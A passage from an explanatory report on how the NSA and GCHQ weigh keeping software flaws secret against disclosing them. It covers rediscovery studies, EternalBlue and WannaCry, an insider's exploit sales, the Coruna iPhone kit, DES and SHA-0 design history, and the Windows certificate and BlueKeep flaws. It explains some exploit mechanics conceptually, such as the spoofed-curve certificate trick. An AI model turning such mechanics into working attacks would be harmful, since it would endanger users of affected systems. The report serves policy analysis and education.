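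The choice is less obvious when a product has hundreds of undiscovered flaws. Fixing one does little to keep out a determined attacker, which favours keeping it secret, but an agency with hundreds to choose from also loses little by disclosing one. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify when a flaw is hard to replace and affects few people besides the target, such as one in specialised equipment that a foreign military uses. A flaw in a common firewall is the hardest to justify keeping secret, because an AI tool could soon find the agency another way in, and secrecy would leave thousands of companies exposed.

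## How dangerous is it to keep a flaw secret?

Others can learn about a flaw that an agency keeps secret in two ways. They may find it independently, which researchers call rediscovery, or someone may steal, sell or publish the exploit that the agency uses. Estimates of how often rediscovery happens differ widely. Nobody has a reliable rate for leaks, and the evidence comes from a few cases, one of which disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts.

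### How often others find the same flaw

The lower estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with historic ties to the military. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 and checked how many had since become public. According to the news site CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered 0.87 per cent of a given stock of flaws after 90 days, about 5.7 per cent after a year, and 40 per cent after 14 years.

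The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, but The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer. RAND found no pattern that separated the short-lived flaws from the long-lived ones. Flaws did not disappear sooner if they were severe or in popular programs. This is a problem for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose board is supposed to judge how easily someone else could find each flaw.

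The higher estimate comes from Harvard. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties had separately reported the same serious flaw to a product's maker. Their first version, in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent, as Naked Security reported. In October they lowered it. They had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database, but some duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same bug twice, and others from one person doing so. After checking the records by hand, they arrived at these figures:

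| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

They also removed their suggestion that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had reached that figure in the July version by combining their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. In the revision they said that no public research showed how the government's flaws differ from other people's, so any such figure would be an educated guess.

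### Why the two studies disagree

The teams studied different kinds of flaw. RAND's sample came from a group that builds exploits, so somebody had thought these flaws worth attacking. About 60 per cent were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. The Harvard flaws were all in open-source code, which anyone can read, and some may not have been exploitable. Many people look for bugs in Chrome and Android, often with similar tools and for the same cash rewards, so they are more likely to find the same ones.

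The teams also counted different events. RAND counted a flaw as found once it became public. The Harvard team counted only second reports that arrived before the maker published a patch, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already fixed. The time between the first report and the patch can be as short as a week for an open-source project, so this method misses many rediscoveries. The method also depends on good records. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

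Neither study measures how often hostile agencies find the same flaws, which is what matters most to the public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy want to know this, whereas RAND measured how often flaws become public. RAND's figure could therefore understate or overstate the danger. A foreign spy agency that found a flaw would keep quiet about it, so RAND would not have counted that discovery. But honest researchers presumably made many of the discoveries RAND did count. When one of them reports a flaw that an agency has kept secret, it gets patched, which protects the public and deprives the agency of a tool.

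RAND's sample looks like the better match for flaws that an agency has chosen because they are hard to find. But it is small and comes from one anonymous supplier, and outsiders can't check it. It has accurate dates for only 61 per cent of the flaws. RAND's results also differ from the experience of Logan Brown, president of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, who told Motherboard that an exploit lasts about one year on average and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

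### The risk over several years

A small yearly risk adds up if an agency keeps a flaw for a long time. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds the flaw in a given year. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − r, and the chance that nobody finds it for *t* years in a row is (1 − r)ᵗ. The chance that somebody has found it by then is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | After 5 years | After 10 years |
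|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% | Harvard, revised | 49% | 74% |
| 15% | Harvard, first version, low end | 56% | 80% |
| 20% | Harvard, first version, high end | 67% | 89% |

The formula assumes that the rate stays the same every year, however long a flaw has already been kept secret. RAND's data do not fit this assumption well. At a constant 5.7 per cent a year, others would have found 56 per cent of the flaws after 14 years, but the actual figure was 40 per cent. A constant rate of about 3.6 per cent would produce that 40 per cent, and it would put the five-year risk at only 17 per cent. One likely reason for the poor fit is that people find the easy flaws early, leaving those that are harder to find.

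The Harvard rows need more caution. They show how sensitive the answer is to *r*, but should not be read as forecasts. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9 per cent of the flaws within a month of the first report, but only 10.2 per cent within a year, partly because patches came out. Putting 12.7 or 20 per cent into the formula assumes that a figure gathered mostly over a few weeks would repeat every year.

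The formula also describes only one flaw, while an agency holds many. If it held 50 flaws at RAND's rate, it should expect others to find about three in a year. Any given flaw would probably stay secret that year, but the chance that all 50 would is only about 5 per cent.

RAND concluded that disclosing a flaw may protect people only modestly and that stockpiling can be reasonable, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017). But Herr told CyberScoop, when the first version came out, that with a rediscovery rate this high the government should keep fewer flaws or subject them to "more aggressive scrutiny". The rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep a flaw secret, because the harm from a rediscovery also depends on how many people use the product.

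### Whether AI makes rediscovery more likely

Both studies use data from before AI systems were any good at finding flaws. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Google reported in 2026 that hackers had for the first time used AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, which would have let them get past two-factor authentication. The case shows that AI can supply attackers with new flaws, but not how often an agency already has the same ones.

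AI will probably increase this overlap, though, by helping rivals find more flaws. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and a rival finds 100 of them at random. The rival then has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given flaw the agency holds. If AI lets the rival find 500, the chance is one in two. Real searches are not random, and two teams that use the same AI model may search the same parts of the code, which would make overlap more likely still. Herr and colleagues made a similar point in 2017 about fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. When a tool is widely available, criminals are more likely to have it too.

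Makers also have these tools. If a maker finds the agency's flaw first, it will fix the flaw, which makes the public safer but ends the agency's secret early. AI should therefore raise *r*, but nobody can yet say by how much.

### How EternalBlue got out

The formula leaves out leaks. If an exploit also had a 3 per cent chance of leaking each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the five-year risk at RAND's rate would rise from 25 to 36 per cent. Leaks also do more damage than rediscovery, because they supply finished code and can expose dozens of tools on the same day, while someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to write an exploit for it.

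The best-known case is EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that an NSA employee had feared would endanger the whole Department of Defense if it got out. It used a flaw in an old version of SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files and printers. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from one format to another, it could miscalculate the list's length and set aside too little memory. The excess data then overwrote adjacent memory, and an attacker could include instructions in that data that the computer would run. The victim did not have to click on anything, so the exploit was well suited to a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

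The events went as follows:

1. **About 2011 to early 2017.** The NSA used the exploit for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*.
2. **August 2016.** A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools for breaking into firewalls and offered to auction others.
3. **January 2017.** The group advertised a set of Windows tools and listed their names.
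4. **Early 2017.** The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw, reportedly because it knew that it had lost the exploit. The exact date is not public.
5. **14 March 2017.** Microsoft released a patch for the versions of Windows that it still supported.
6. **14 April 2017.** The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
7. **12 May 2017.** WannaCry, a worm built on EternalBlue, began to spread.
8. **27 June 2017.** NotPetya, a more destructive worm that also used EternalBlue, began to spread from Ukraine.

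WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, limited its spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. Most copies shut down once the address was registered. Cyence, a company that models the cost of cyberattacks, estimated the worldwide damage at about $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

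Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) and another 603 NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. In five areas, patients had to travel further to reach an emergency department. The auditors identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the real total was over 19,000. The Department of Health later estimated the cost at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer repairs and support.

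NotPetya did more damage. The American and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread through the networks of international companies that did business in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House estimate put the global total at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue was only partly to blame, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones.

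Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. An agency can also lose control of a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group now widely linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

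The Shadow Brokers' files also provide a small sample for testing how often others rediscover flaws that a government keeps secret. Herr and colleagues note that someone outside the NSA had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against treating this as a 20 per cent rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock of flaws leaked or whether the sample was typical.

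### The objection that a patch already existed

Microsoft's patch came out 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Rick Ledgett, the former NSA deputy director, has argued that the people who did not install it were therefore mainly at fault. Evidence from the NHS partly supports him. In March and again in April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's computer systems, had told trusts to install the patch. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The National Audit Office concluded that the trusts could have protected themselves with ordinary precautions.

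But the patch existed because the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw, and by most accounts it did so only after losing control of the exploit. The Shadow Brokers then happened to wait a month after the patch before publishing. Cisco had no chance to prepare a patch in August 2016, when the group's first release included an exploit for a firewall flaw the company didn't know about. Reuters reported that the NSA had known for about three years that the tools in that release might be exposed, and had watched for signs that someone was using them instead of warning the manufacturers.

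If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first started using it, organisations would have had years to install the patch instead of eight weeks. Windows XP machines would have received it too, because Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. Instead, Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch for XP after WannaCry had begun to spread. Earlier disclosure would also have kept the NSA's finished code out of criminals' hands. They could still have studied the patch and written their own exploit, but that would have taken skill and time.

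Some neglected computers would have stayed vulnerable whatever the NSA did, and former officials described the intelligence that EternalBlue produced as exceptional. Even so, the patch is a better argument for disclosure than for secrecy, because the NSA's late warning protected everyone who acted on it and an earlier one would have protected more people.

### The executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

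Agencies also buy exploits from private companies, so their secrecy depends on those companies' staff too. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that finds flaws and builds exploits. According to Lawfare, he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

According to the Department of Justice's February 2026 press release *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the manager admitted stealing eight "cyber-exploit components" over three years and selling them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. He signed written contracts that included further payments for continued support. His employer, which had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies, lost $35 million. The judge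 sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery.

The press release does not name the employer, but CyberScoop and Lawfare both identify it as Trenchant. The prosecutor said the tools would have let Russia get into "millions of digital devices", but no public evidence shows what the buyer did with them. The Justice Department has not said which products the exploits attacked, so users can't tell whether they were at risk.

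The case is a problem for NOBUS because a senior manager who was authorized to handle the exploits copied and sold them. The secrecy failed without any technical mistake, and without anyone rediscovering a flaw or breaking into an agency's network. An agency can vet its suppliers, but several allied governments may rely on the same supplier, and any of them can lose its exclusive access through one person it doesn't employ.

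### Coruna

In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a set of tools for breaking into iPhones. Coruna contained 23 exploits, which its makers had combined into five complete chains. Each chain starts when someone opens a web page on a vulnerable phone and ends with the attacker in control of the device. Together, the chains covered versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

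Google saw three different groups use the kit in 2025. In February it captured parts of an exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using against selected targets. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group put the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake financial websites. They used it to attack any vulnerable iPhone that visited, in any location, and search it for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

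Coruna has since spread further. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, traced an operation that used paid online advertisements to deliver exploits from Coruna and a similar family, DarkSword. Between May and November 2026, they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains, with targets in over 47 countries.

As with EternalBlue, patches existed. By January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, Apple had fixed all five browser flaws that start the chains. People were safe if they had current software or had turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting. The flaws were no longer secret, so it was the escape of expertly written code that harmed the later victims. Google also warned that attackers can reuse the kit's techniques with new flaws.

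Whether Coruna came from a government supplier is less certain than some headlines suggest. The evidence varies in strength:

- **Google** names no maker and no government. It says the comments in the code are in native English, and that two of the exploits attack flaws that Operation Triangulation had also used. Triangulation was a hacking campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Russia accused the NSA of it, and according to PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life*, the US government has neither confirmed nor denied this.
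- **Kaspersky** went further, according to a summary on daily.dev. It found that one of Coruna's exploits was a direct update of the one in Triangulation. This suggests that both came from the same developers, or that one team had the other's source code. It doesn't identify either.
- **iVerify**, a phone security company that studied the kit independently, has used wording of different strengths. Its summary, iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026), gives the attribution as "Built by the United States", followed by a leak or theft. Its longer report claimed only "some evidence" that the kit was a leaked American framework. Its co-founder, Rocky Cole, called the tools "very likely" the US government's.
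- **Two former L3Harris employees** told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both knew the company's iPhone tools. Both spoke anonymously.

Together, these facts make an American contractor the most likely source of at least part of the kit, but they do not prove it. Neither L3Harris nor the US government has publicly confirmed it, and no published document shows that an American agency bought or used Coruna.

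The suggestion that Williams sold Coruna is weaker still, though some facts fit it. He ran the division that the two former employees named, he was stealing from it during the right years, and a suspected Russian group later had the kit. But he admitted to taking eight components, and the court announcements do not mention Coruna or say that any of the eight were for iPhones. Google first found the kit with a surveillance company's customer and says it is "unclear" how it spread from there. Williams's role in the leak remains a suspicion until someone matches the stolen components to Coruna's code.

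## When have these agencies made the public safer?

The NSA and GCHQ have also strengthened products that the public relied on, and reported flaws that they could have kept for spying. In the best-documented early case, the NSA helped make the Data Encryption Standard (DES) harder to break by mathematical analysis, but it also shortened the key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

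### Two aims in one cipher

In 1973 NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked companies for an encryption method to protect unclassified government data. The first replies were poor, so the NSA began designing one itself. It then learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was improving Lucifer, a cipher IBM had supplied to a London bank for its cash machines. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him.

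A declassified NSA history describes a disagreement inside the agency over whether to help with a strong public cipher. Such a cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the NSA wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the phone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale, which was a reason for better protection at home. The NSA decided to help.

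The agency then looked for ways to limit the damage to its offensive mission. According to the history, it considered whether a standard could resist everything except a "massive brute force attack" and still be broken by very expensive techniques. It worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher's substitution tables. It also tried to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

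### How the substitution tables resisted a secret attack

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round takes half the block, repeats some of its bits to make 48, and combines them with 48 bits of the key by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. Eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each turn six of the resulting bits into four. The round shuffles these 32 bits and XORs them into the other half of the block. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, a codebreaker could find the key by solving linear equations.

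Differential cryptanalysis tracks the difference between two messages, because XORing both with the same key leaves that difference unchanged. Suppose six bits of one message are 101100 and the corresponding bits of the other are 011000, a difference of 110100. If the key bits are 010011, XOR produces S-box inputs of 111111 and 001011, which also differ by 110100. This works for any key, so an attacker can know the difference going into the S-box without knowing the key.

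The output difference is uncertain, but some output differences are much more likely than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from the first S-box. An input difference of 110100 can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of them occurs for a quarter of the input pairs with that difference. The attacker links likely steps like this into a path through the cipher, gets a huge number of message pairs encrypted, and looks for pairs whose final difference fits the path. Those pairs reveal parts of the key.

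The chance that a pair follows the whole path is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box it disturbs. IBM's designers therefore tried to make every step unlikely and every path disturb many S-boxes. One rule was that no output difference could occur for more than a quarter of the input pairs. Another was that changing one input bit had to change at least two output bits, which would then disturb more S-boxes in later rounds.

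The best-known path disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The chance of getting the result the attacker needs in such a round is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The path has to hold for 12 rounds, six of which disturb S-boxes, so a pair has about one chance in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, of following it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the attack in the early 1990s, estimated that it would need about that many messages. There are 450 times as many possible keys, but an attacker can try keys on their own computers, whereas the differential attack needs the victim's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text that the attacker has chosen.

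Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, wrote that IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Critics took the secrecy as a sign of a back door. Coppersmith replied that it hid the cipher's strengths. He was defending his own work, but outsiders have been able to test the S-boxes since they were published. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a later retrospective, concluded that the changes to the S-boxes helped DES withstand attacks that were not public in 1977.

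How much credit the NSA deserves is less clear. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design, while the NSA's history describes close cooperation. The NSA helped to protect DES users from the attack, but the secrecy preserved its own chance to use the attack on others and left people who used other ciphers at risk. In 1988 and 1990, researchers used related ideas to break versions of FEAL, a Japanese cipher whose designers, unlike IBM, had received no private warning.

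### What the shorter key cost

The S-boxes did not stop anyone from trying every key. At a government workshop in 1976, officials said this would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day. The Senate committee reported that most of the scientists it consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

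DES stayed in use for much longer. In 1987 the NSA proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but the banks had invested heavily in DES and asked to keep it. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. Cautious users could apply it three times with different keys (triple-DES), but many products still applied it only once.

In July 1998 EFF announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, testing over 88 billion keys a second. It had been lucky to finish so soon, since it had searched only about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, the three key lengths that IBM and the NSA had discussed would have given very different protection:

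| Key length | Longest possible search |
|---|---|
| 48 bits, the NSA's proposal | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits, the compromise | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits, the original length | 6.6 years |

The following January, according to EFF (1999), the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers found another key in under 23 hours. A 64-bit key would eventually have become unsafe too, but users would have had more time to change ciphers.

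The government had not warned DES users. As late as June 1998, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a senior Justice Department official denied that the FBI could crack DES. DES shows how an agency can protect people against most attackers and still leave itself a way in. The 56-bit key worked as a NOBUS ("nobody but us") weakness only while few had the computing power to break it.

Through DES, the NSA also unintentionally helped to create the outside experts who would later check its work. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break DES, or at least to understand what the NSA had changed.

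### The correction to SHA-0

The NSA's next change to a public standard turned out better. In 1993 NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, which the NSA had designed. A hash function reduces a document to a short fingerprint, and a digital signature covers only that fingerprint. Two documents with the same fingerprint are called a collision. If someone can make a harmless document and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the harmless one is also valid on the harmful one.

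In 1995 NIST replaced SHA-0 with SHA-1 at the NSA's request. Both versions expand 16 words of 32 bits each into 80 words by XORing earlier words together. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker can plan changes in one position without disturbing the others. The only change in SHA-1 was to rotate each new word by one bit, which mixes the positions.

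The NSA said that SHA-1 fixed a weakness in SHA-0 but did not explain the weakness. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that could find a SHA-0 collision in about 2⁶¹ steps, instead of the 2⁸⁰ expected of a sound design. The attack did not work on SHA-1. Joux and his colleagues produced a SHA-0 collision in 2004, and nobody published one for SHA-1 until 2017. The NSA had corrected its own mistake before the public knew about it, and nobody has found a hidden weakness in the correction.

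### SELinux and Ghidra

In December 2000 the NSA also released SELinux, a free set of changes to the Linux operating system that limits what each program may do. On an ordinary Linux machine at the time, an intruder who took over a web server running with full privileges could read or change almost anything. SELinux can confine the server to the files and network connections it needs, even when it runs with those privileges. Linux's developers added it to the main version in 2003, and Android later adopted it to separate apps from the rest of the phone.

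Ghidra, which the NSA released in March 2019, turns a compiled program back into something close to readable source code. Defenders use such tools to study malware and look for flaws, and the leading commercial alternative cost thousands of dollars. Attackers can use Ghidra too, as can foreign analysts who want to analyze the NSA's malware.

The NSA published the source code of both tools, so outsiders can check it for back doors. Soon after Ghidra came out, a British researcher noticed that its debugging mode accepted connections from other computers, which could have let an outsider run code on the user's machine. The flaw looked like a mistake and was easy to fix. Inspecting the code can't prove that there is no back door, but it means users don't have to rely only on the agency's word.

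### The Windows certificate flaw

Reporting a flaw in someone else's product is a harder test for an agency, because it may lose a way of spying. On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched CVE-2020-0601, a flaw the NSA had found in how Windows checks certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website or software company. Windows trusts it if the signatures lead back to one of a few root authorities.

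Some root certificates use elliptic curves, as Dual_EC does. The authority keeps a number *k* secret and publishes a starting point G and the public key K = kG. An outsider can't feasibly recover *k* from these. But a certificate could specify its own starting point, and when Windows compared a certificate with a root it already trusted, it checked that K matched without properly checking G.

An attacker could therefore keep the genuine K and choose a new starting point. The easiest choice is G′ = K with the secret number 1, because 1 × K = K. On the small curve used earlier to explain Dual_EC, suppose G is (5, 1) and the authority's secret is 7, so its public key is (0, 6). Without finding the 7, the attacker can create a false root certificate with (0, 6) as both the starting point and the public key, and sign with the secret number 1. Because the public key matches, Windows treats the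 false root as the real one and accepts any website or program whose certificate the attacker signs with it.

NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) told administrators to look for certificates that contain a trusted public key but have curve settings that only partly match a standard curve. A false certificate of this kind could exploit a flaw in Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 and 2019 to make malware look like a program from a trusted company, or to help an eavesdropper impersonate a secure website.

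The NSA correctly expected skilled attackers to understand the flaw very quickly. Within about a day, a researcher, Saleem Rashid, posted pictures of a Rick Astley music video apparently playing on the NSA's website. Neither Microsoft nor the NSA had seen anyone use the flaw before the patch, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA*. A US government assessment from February 2025 lists exploitation as "active", according to CIRCL's *CVE-2020-0601 (GCVE-0-2020-0601)* (2020). The patch therefore closed a flaw that attackers later used, although publishing the patch may have taught some of them how to exploit it.

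### BlueKeep

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a potentially more destructive Windows flaw, which became known as BlueKeep, the year before. Microsoft patched it on 14 May 2019 and credited the centre. The flaw was in the service that lets people use a Windows computer remotely. An attacker could make Windows list one of its internal channels twice. When Windows closed one entry, it released the channel's memory, but the other entry still pointed there. The attacker could then fill that memory with their own data and take control of the computer without a password.

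Like EternalBlue, BlueKeep could let a worm spread. It affected Windows 7 and several older versions, and Microsoft again issued a patch for Windows XP. Two weeks later a scan still found nearly a million vulnerable machines on the internet. In November criminals used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no worm on the scale of WannaCry followed.

This time Microsoft had a patch for BlueKeep ready before any attack was publicly known, and criminals had no leaked government exploit to use. Nobody outside the agencies knows when GCHQ first learned of the flaw or whether GCHQ had used it. If GCHQ reported the flaw soon after finding it, the agency gave up access to a very large number of computers.

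### Active Cyber Defence

The NCSC's Active Cyber Defence programme, which began soon after the centre opened in 2016, deals more with everyday fraud than with secret flaws. Through it, the NCSC asks hosting companies to remove fake websites, helps email providers reject messages that falsely claim to come from a government address, and stops public-sector computers from connecting to web addresses known to be malicious.

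According to the centre's published results, the typical time that a website impersonating the British government stayed online fell from 42 hours to 10 in the first year. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords or bank details) fell from just over 5 per cent in mid-2016 to about 3 per cent in late 2017. The tax authority was the 16th most imitated brand in the world in 2016, but had dropped out of the top 100 by the end of 2018. That year the programme also blocked fraudulent emails about an airport, which were aimed at about 200,000 people and used a non-existent government address.

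The removal time is the most convincing of these figures, because it measures something the NCSC was directly trying to change. Britain's share of phishing would also fall if criminals set up more sites elsewhere, and the tax authority was improving its own email security at the time. The NCSC was also reporting on its own work, without a comparison group. Still, the public has worse measurements for almost all other defensive work by intelligence agencies.

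### What makes an agency choose defence

Four explanations could account for these decisions. The agency's own government may be exposed, rivals may be likely to find the flaw, the flaw may have little value for spying, or the agency's leaders may want to rebuild public trust. Each can fit the earlier model, in which an agency keeps a flaw if its intelligence value *B* is greater than *sL*, the part of the public's loss that the agency counts. Exposed government systems raise *s*, likely rediscovery raises *L*, and a less useful flaw has a lower *B*. If the agency also values the goodwill it gains from disclosure, *T*, it will keep the flaw only when

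B > sL + T

In the earlier example, *B* was 20 and *sL* was 10. The agency would disclose the flaw if exposure of its own systems raised *s* from one-tenth to a quarter, or if it valued the goodwill at more than 10.

Agencies may have helped because **their own country's systems were exposed**. This explanation fits DES best, because the NSA's history directly links the decision to help with Soviet interception of American calls. It also fits SHA-0, which was a federal standard, and the certificate flaw. Windows 7 did not have that flaw, so it mainly threatened organisations that had moved to newer versions, as the US Department of Defense had. The NHS's experience with WannaCry gave Britain a similar reason to report BlueKeep. But exposure cannot be enough, because the American government was also exposed to EternalBlue, and the NSA kept that flaw secret for more than five years.

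**Rivals likely to find the flaw.** SHA-0 fits reasonably well, since its design was public and academics found the weakness three years after the correction. The certificate flaw was easy to exploit once somebody noticed it, although the NSA's public warning was about what attackers would learn after the patch. BlueKeep fits less well because it had been in Windows since at least XP, released in 2001, without any public report.

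**Little intelligence value.** Active Cyber Defence is the clearest example, because GCHQ loses little intelligence by removing a fake tax website. The NSA gave up somewhat more by releasing SELinux and Ghidra, since they also help its targets, but the releases did not end any known operation. Fixing SHA-0 may have seemed to give up little, because a collision lets someone forge a signature but not read a message. But forgery can also be valuable to spies. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spying software that had used a collision in an older hash function to pose as a Microsoft update. The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed it. The certificate flaw offered a similar disguise, so the NSA probably gave up something useful by reporting it.

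The wish to rebuild trust explains the publicity better than it explains the disclosures themselves. According to *National Interest Wins Out as the NSA Alerts Microsoft* (Saggin, 2023), the certificate flaw was the first for which the NSA publicly took credit, but the agency had been reporting flaws to companies for years. TechTarget suggested that the NSA might be changing course after years of criticism for hoarding flaws, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the disclosure was part of a new initiative called "Turn a New Leaf". Ghidra and BlueKeep also came in the years after Snowden and WannaCry, when both agencies had reputations to repair. Rebuilding trust does not explain why the NSA corrected SHA-0, since the agency did so without giving the public a reason to trust it more.

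Risk to the government's own systems therefore looks necessary in most of these cases, but not sufficient. An agency is most likely to disclose a flaw when its own government runs the affected systems, others could easily exploit the flaw, and the agency has another way to reach its targets. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and the agencies have not published the deliberations needed to test it.

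### Why the successes don't settle the balance

Agencies choose which successes to publish, and the public usually learns about their failures from leaks or outside researchers, so neither group of cases is a fair sample. Disclosure statistics leave out the flaws that agencies keep secret, and a patch announcement could follow either a prompt warning from an agency or years of spying that used the flaw.

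Even a candid official account can omit important facts. When the NSA released its history in 2007, it disclosed that it had compromised on a 56-bit key for DES, but it blacked out most of the passage explaining that it had wanted 48 bits and why. Only a later release showed that the NSA had considered keeping the cipher weak enough for an expensive attack to break.

The benefits are also hard to count. Nobody knows how many hospitals a BlueKeep worm would have shut down, or whether another researcher would have reported the flaw a month later. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that the agencies always put offence ahead of defence, but they cannot show how often the agencies do so, because that depends on flaws they are still keeping secret and decisions they have never announced.

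## Why do some cryptographers distrust NSA advice on post-quantum cryptography?

In 2015 the NSA announced that it would move American national security systems to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It now requires those systems to agree on keys using ML-KEM, which NIST published as a standard in August 2024. Daniel J. Bernstein, who helped piece together the history of Dual_EC, objects mainly to the NSA's view that people can safely use ML-KEM without an older method alongside it. He also objects to how little the public could see of the agency's part in the selection. Neither he nor anyone else has found a back door in ML-KEM.

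### Recording now, decrypting later

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and this lets it solve a few kinds of problem much faster than an ordinary computer can. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and find discrete logarithms. RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography are secure only while those problems are hard to solve. Nobody has built a big enough machine, but estimates of the size needed have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million.

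An attacker can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, as Patton and Schwabe (2025) explain in *Prepping for post-quantum*. Current and former intelligence officials cited in The Seattle Times' *The Race to Save Our Secrets From the Computers of the Future* thought China was probably already doing this. The NSA gave the same warning about America's adversaries in December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA can do it too. Its internal rules from 2009, which Snowden leaked, let it keep encrypted messages for as long as they were useful to its codebreakers. A weakness in post-quantum encryption would therefore be valuable to an agency even if it took ten years to exploit.

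### How ML-KEM works

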